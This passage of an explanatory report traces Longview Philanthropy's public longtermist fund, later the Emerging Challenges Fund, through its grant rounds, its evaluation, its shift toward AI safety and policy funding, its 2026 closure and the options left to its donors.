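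Townsend could check an older Longview grant, made outside the fund, more thoroughly because he knew the recipient. Longview had made specific forecasts of what the recipient would achieve but had not fully checked them in its own follow-up. Townsend compared them with public information and found that the recipient had done as well as expected or better. This is the evaluation's best evidence about results, but it covers only one grant. Townsend also noticed that Longview had recorded only good points about the people it was funding.

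Other investigations were less detailed. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it was considering a renewal. In at least one case there was very little discussion of the grant's size. The amount of reasoning varied widely, mostly with the size of the grant, although Townsend couldn't tell how much of the variation came from what Longview had chosen to share. Several other grantmakers used a fixed funding bar to keep their decisions consistent. Longview used an informal approach, but told Townsend it would consider changing this if it started making many more grants.

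Townsend concluded that the Longtermism Fund was more likely than the Long-Term Future Fund to replace money from Open Philanthropy or the donors Longview advised, and less likely to pay for something that would otherwise have gone unfunded. He did not necessarily count this against Longview, as long as it coordinated well with other funders. He saw references to Longview and another funder agreeing on how to split the cost of a project. In another case, Longview had set its contribution to avoid a standoff in which each funder waits for the others to pay. But he had not checked any example of this coordination in detail, so the claim that displaced money went to good use still rested largely on trust.

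Giving What We Can recommended both funds. It recommended Longview's fund partly because it knew of no clearly better option, though it had not yet evaluated Founders Pledge's comparable fund. Two of the reviewers who commented on a draft were from Founders Pledge.

Townsend was most critical of the work of his own organisation, Giving What We Can, which had written the public grant reports. In almost every case where he could see Longview's internal reasoning, it included possible harms or arguments against the grant. The public reports left these out, so donors who had picked the Longtermism Fund for its clear explanations read only the case in favour. Townsend attributed the omissions largely to Giving What We Can. The Long-Term Future Fund published less about its grants, but what it did publish was more even-handed.

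## What did the fund do after its first round?

The fund's second round, in August 2023, was more than three times the size of its first. It gave $562,000 to five projects. Together with the $175,000 granted in December, this used up nearly all the money donors had given by then. The report on the second round came out two months late.

### August 2023

The largest grant, $220,000, went to ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center that later became a separate organisation called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Its staff test whether the newest AI systems could do catastrophic harm. Giving What We Can explained the grant by describing a two-step approach to governing AI. First, before a developer releases a powerful system, someone checks whether it is capable of dangerous activities. If it is, the developer must give strong guarantees that the system will not carry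 them out. ARC Evals worked mainly on the first step, and had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test GPT-4 and Claude before their release.

This time donors also learned that ARC Evals needed millions of dollars for its plans over the next 18 months, so the fund was covering only a small part of the gap. Longview expected the grant to go mostly to staff, and perhaps to computing if other fundraising went well.

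The other AI grant, $110,000, supported Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard, who study what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer, a field called interpretability. They planned to spend it mainly on a computing cluster and on graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. Longview based its recommendation on other experts' excellent reviews of their earlier work.

Two grants went to biosecurity. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, received $100,000 for a workshop where experts would recommend ways to discourage governments from developing biological weapons. Harvard's Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics received $80,000 towards the salary of a director of research and administration. Longview thought that a good administrator would make all of the centre's work more effective. That work included early research on whether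 deliberately infecting volunteers could speed up COVID-19 vaccine trials.

The last grant, $52,000, paid for a project at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. Specialists in nuclear weapons and in risk analysis would meet to map the ways a crisis could escalate to nuclear war, estimate how likely each was, and compare policies for preventing them.

Most of this money had a narrower purpose than the first round's. SecureBio had three uses for its first-round grant, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative could spend its grant on only one project. The narrower purpose makes it easier to check later whether the work was done.

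### A new owner and a new name

Giving What We Can gave up its part in the fund in November 2023 so that it could judge the fund more impartially. Townsend explains in *Evaluation report* (2023) that Giving What We Can considered several options for the fund's future before Longview agreed to take full ownership. Giving What We Can wrote to all previous donors on 28 November. Townsend said the change would not materially affect the grantmaking and mainly meant that Longview would publish its own reports.

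This explains the handover, but Townsend did not explain why the fund was also renamed the Emerging Challenges Fund. The old name had never described its grants very well. Only the $30,000 grant to Rethink Priorities was categorised as promoting and developing longtermist ideas. Townsend pointed out that improving the long-run future and reducing global catastrophic risks are different aims, though most current work to improve the long-run future consists of reducing those risks. A donor could want to prevent an engineered pandemic without having any view about people born in a thousand years, and the new name no longer suggested that donors needed one. Longview later described the fund's purpose as dealing with threats to global security "over the next decade".

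### December 2023

Longview made three more grants that year, worth $170,000:

- **FAR.AI**, an AI safety research organisation, received $100,000.
- **Blueprint Biosecurity** received $50,000 for research on far-UVC, the germ-killing light that SecureBio had hoped to test in people.
- **Brown University and the Oregon Research Institute** shared $20,000 for work on bias in decisions about nuclear weapons.

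Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, reproduces an old version of the fund's page that lists a separate grants report for December 2023.

The far-UVC grant followed work by one of the first grantees. Longview Philanthropy thought the evidence on skin was already very good, and cited the review that Görlitz, Justen and their colleagues had written with SecureBio's founder. The evidence on eyes was thinner, and the American workplace limit for eye exposure was about three times stricter than the one for skin. Blueprint Biosecurity would therefore commission outside researchers to find out at what dose, if any, the light irritates the eye. It was also looking into air quality, because far-UVC produces a little ozone, which reacts with vapours from products such as scented cleaners to form fine particles that can harm the lungs.

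Longview thought far-UVC might prove impractical at the strength needed to slow a pandemic, and noted that the lamps were too expensive to install in a large share of indoor spaces. Its public account of this grant was more even-handed than the fund's earlier reports, as Townsend had urged.

### What the 2023 grants achieved

With its 2024 report, Longview Philanthropy published a one-line result for each of the eight grants from 2023.

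| Recipient | Result reported by Longview | Extra money from Longview's other funds or partners |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Automated its tests of AI systems | Yes |
| Harvard interpretability | Investigated the beliefs and guardrails of language models | Yes |
| FAR.AI | Found weaknesses in superhuman AI | No |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Shaped the Biological Weapons Convention | No |
| Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics | Supplemented research funding on catastrophic biological risks | No |
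| Blueprint Biosecurity | Prompted Project AIR, a plan for far-UVC | Yes |
| Carnegie Endowment | Showed that escalation risks are highly uncertain | Yes |
| Brown and Oregon Research Institute | Protected nuclear decisions from bias | Yes |

The organisation that chose the grants wrote these summaries, and some make stronger claims than others. It would be remarkable for a $100,000 project to have shaped the Biological Weapons Convention, the international treaty that bans such weapons, but the summary does not specify what changed. The line about the disease centre describes how the money was used and gives no result. The summary of Carnegie's project is the most modest. The project aimed to build a common understanding of how nuclear war might start, and it reportedly established how uncertain the risks are. That is useful to know, though probably less than its organisers had hoped for.

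FAR.AI's result is easier to check because it probably comes from the organisation's published research on the board game Go. FAR.AI had found that amateurs could use certain circular patterns to beat Go programs thought to be superhuman. *Beyond the Board* tested three ways of defending the programs. The defences worked against known attacks, but the researchers then found new kinds of attack that beat them. This matters for AI safety because it suggests that a system can be far better than any person at a task and still fail badly when someone looks for its weak points.

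Longview arranged other funding for five of the eight projects, so the fund's donors can claim only part of the credit for those projects' results.

### 2024: emergency money for Europe

At the start of 2024, Longview told Giving What We Can that it typically made grants twice a year and expected the next round between June and August. It reported the whole year's grants together, which totaled $1,293,000.

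| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Six European civil society organisations | $733,000 | Emergency support for work on the EU AI Act |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $210,000 | Promoting non-nuclear deterrence |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | Placing technical experts in government |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $150,000 | Advising on biosecurity and AI policy |
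| Pacific Forum | $50,000 | Unofficial talks between the United States and China |

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, leaves much of the detail for developers of general-purpose models to a Code of Practice. The six organisations had been invited to help draft the code. They got an average of about $122,000 each.

Longview gave three reasons for spending over half of the year's money this way: expert advice to the people implementing the law was important and easy for donors to understand, the groups needed a variety of funders to stay independent, and the need was urgent and the fund could pay quickly. The first two match the fund's original tests, legibility and the benefit of having many donors. Speed was a newer selling point, and a surprising one because the fund's payments had run late the year before. Longview said it wanted these grants to set the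 pattern for the fund.

The six groups were a better fit for the fund than anything in the first round. A group that argues with AI companies over the wording of a rule has to expect questions about who funds it, whereas a research institute at Berkeley can take most of its money from one foundation without anyone doubting its results. Longview's summary did not report what the groups managed to change in the code.

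The Council on Strategic Risks' new grant was fourteen times the size of its first and larger than all the first-round grants combined. That year, Longview marked only Pacific Forum's grant as jointly funded with its partners.

### 2025: AI in every grant?

Longview Philanthropy wrote in November 2025 that the fund had made six grants that year. It described them by theme and referred readers to its annual report for the individual grants. In policy, recipients worked on the rules for advanced AI in the United States and Europe, trained people for government jobs, and arranged discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control. In research, they tested what AI systems could do and how far AI might help someone misuse biology, and studied what rapid progress would mean for society.

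One of the six was probably Panoplia Laboratories. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, lists it as a grantee of the fund for research on AI and biological misuse, but gives no date or amount. Panoplia does not appear among the grants from earlier years, and the subject of its research matches one of the 2025 themes.

Nearly every theme concerned AI. Biology was included as something AI might make more dangerous, and nuclear weapons were covered at most through the talks on arms control. The fund had been moving in this direction since its first round.

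| Period | Total | For AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | $175,000 | $70,000 | 40% |
| August 2023 | $562,000 | $330,000 | 59% |
| December 2023 | $170,000 | $100,000 | 59% |
| 2024 | $1,293,000 | $733,000 to $1,083,000 | 57% to 84% |
| 2025 | Probably $1.3 million to $1.5 million | Most or all | Unknown |

The 2024 figure is a range because the work of Horizon, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Pacific Forum was partly about AI or might have been. The lower figure excludes these three organisations, and the higher one includes all their funding.

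Biosecurity's share of the funding fell the most. It received about a third of the money in each of the first two rounds, but no grant in 2024 was for biosecurity alone. The fund had expected to stop spreading its money if AI proved persistently better, but Longview does not seem to have announced that this had happened. Longview's staffing may partly explain the change, since it reported six grantmakers for AI and four for nuclear weapons going into 2026, and mentioned none for biosecurity.

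### Adding up the total

When Longview Philanthropy closed the fund, it reported total grants of more than $3.5 million. Grants through the end of 2024 came to $2.2 million, which leaves at least $1.3 million for the six grants of 2025 and any payments in 2026 before the closing notice. This is consistent with the $1.5 million that donors gave in 2025. If the six grants totaled between $1.3 million and $1.5 million, they averaged roughly $217,000 to $250,000, about five times the first-round average.

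Joint funding hardly affects this sum. Longview's figures for three of the jointly funded projects from 2023 (METR, Harvard and Carnegie) match what Giving What We Can had announced as the fund's own grants, so they must exclude the partners' money. Pacific Forum's $50,000 may include a partner's share, but that would change the total by at most $50,000.

### Why Longview closed the fund

In a November 2025 post, Longview was still asking the public to give the fund money to spend in 2026. It said the fund let its grantmakers act on urgent opportunities within days. The discussion under the post was almost entirely about Longview's private funds for larger donors and hardly mentioned this one.

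Less than a year later, Longview announced the fund's closure. It said that running a public fund across several causes "requires sustained time and attention", and that its comparative advantage was advising major donors. It called the decision difficult.

Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025, and the public fund's donors supplied about 3% as much. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, its private AI fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025. Longterm Wiki puts the amount paid out at $11.1 million, about three times what the public fund granted in four years. Longview sends the private funds' reports only to donors, which lets it support confidential or riskier projects. Every grant from the public fund, by contrast, needed a case that thousands of people could follow.

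Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund is still open to smaller donors. Longview has no such fund for AI, the cause that had received most of the Emerging Challenges Fund's money, so someone with $500 to give can no longer have Longview choose an AI project for them.

Longview planned the final grant round for late 2026. Donations already on their way counted towards it if they reached Giving What We Can by 30 September 2026. Longview had at least some money for the round, because Giving What We Can had passed on about $128,000, £54,000 and €29,000 from its Risks and Resilience Fund in March and June. Longview also promised a final report before the end of the year, and on 21 November its notice still described the report as forthcoming.

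### What donors can do now

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in the same year. Its managers had decided to step back, partly because they thought they could do more good in other ways. EA Funds replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund, which had a new team and a somewhat different scope. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the research team cannot apply its assessment of the old fund to the new one. Within a few months, Giving What We Can had lost both of the funds it had relied on in this area since 2023.

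It approached eight possible replacements, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready for an evaluation in 2026. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, this fund pays for policy research, unofficial talks between major powers when official diplomacy has stalled, and training for technical experts to work in government. These are close to the projects that the Emerging Challenges Fund supported at Carnegie and Pacific Forum, but they cover only the nuclear part of that fund's work.

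Longview pointed its former donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, but said it had not examined that fund in depth. Until the end of September, Giving What We Can was still splitting that fund's donations between the two closing funds for their last rounds, so money given on this advice would have gone back to them. Giving What We Can will allocate later donations based on its evaluations. If the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund does well, it will probably receive a share, but not all of the money, because many donors care more about other risks. Giving What We Can will hold the rest until it has assessed more grantmakers in early 2027, and the Transformative AI Fund has agreed to take part. It expects to return to quarterly payments from the second quarter. If none of the candidates is good enough, the research team expects to choose projects itself, with advice from experts.

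Giving What We Can argues that waiting is better than making a less informed choice sooner, but a donation made in October 2026 may sit unspent for six months or more. Donors who would rather not wait can give directly to the Transformative AI Fund, the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund or Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. Giving What We Can lists all three as promising but does not recommend them because it has not evaluated them. It aimed to finish evaluating the nuclear fund by December, and in early November its page still listed that evaluation as under way.
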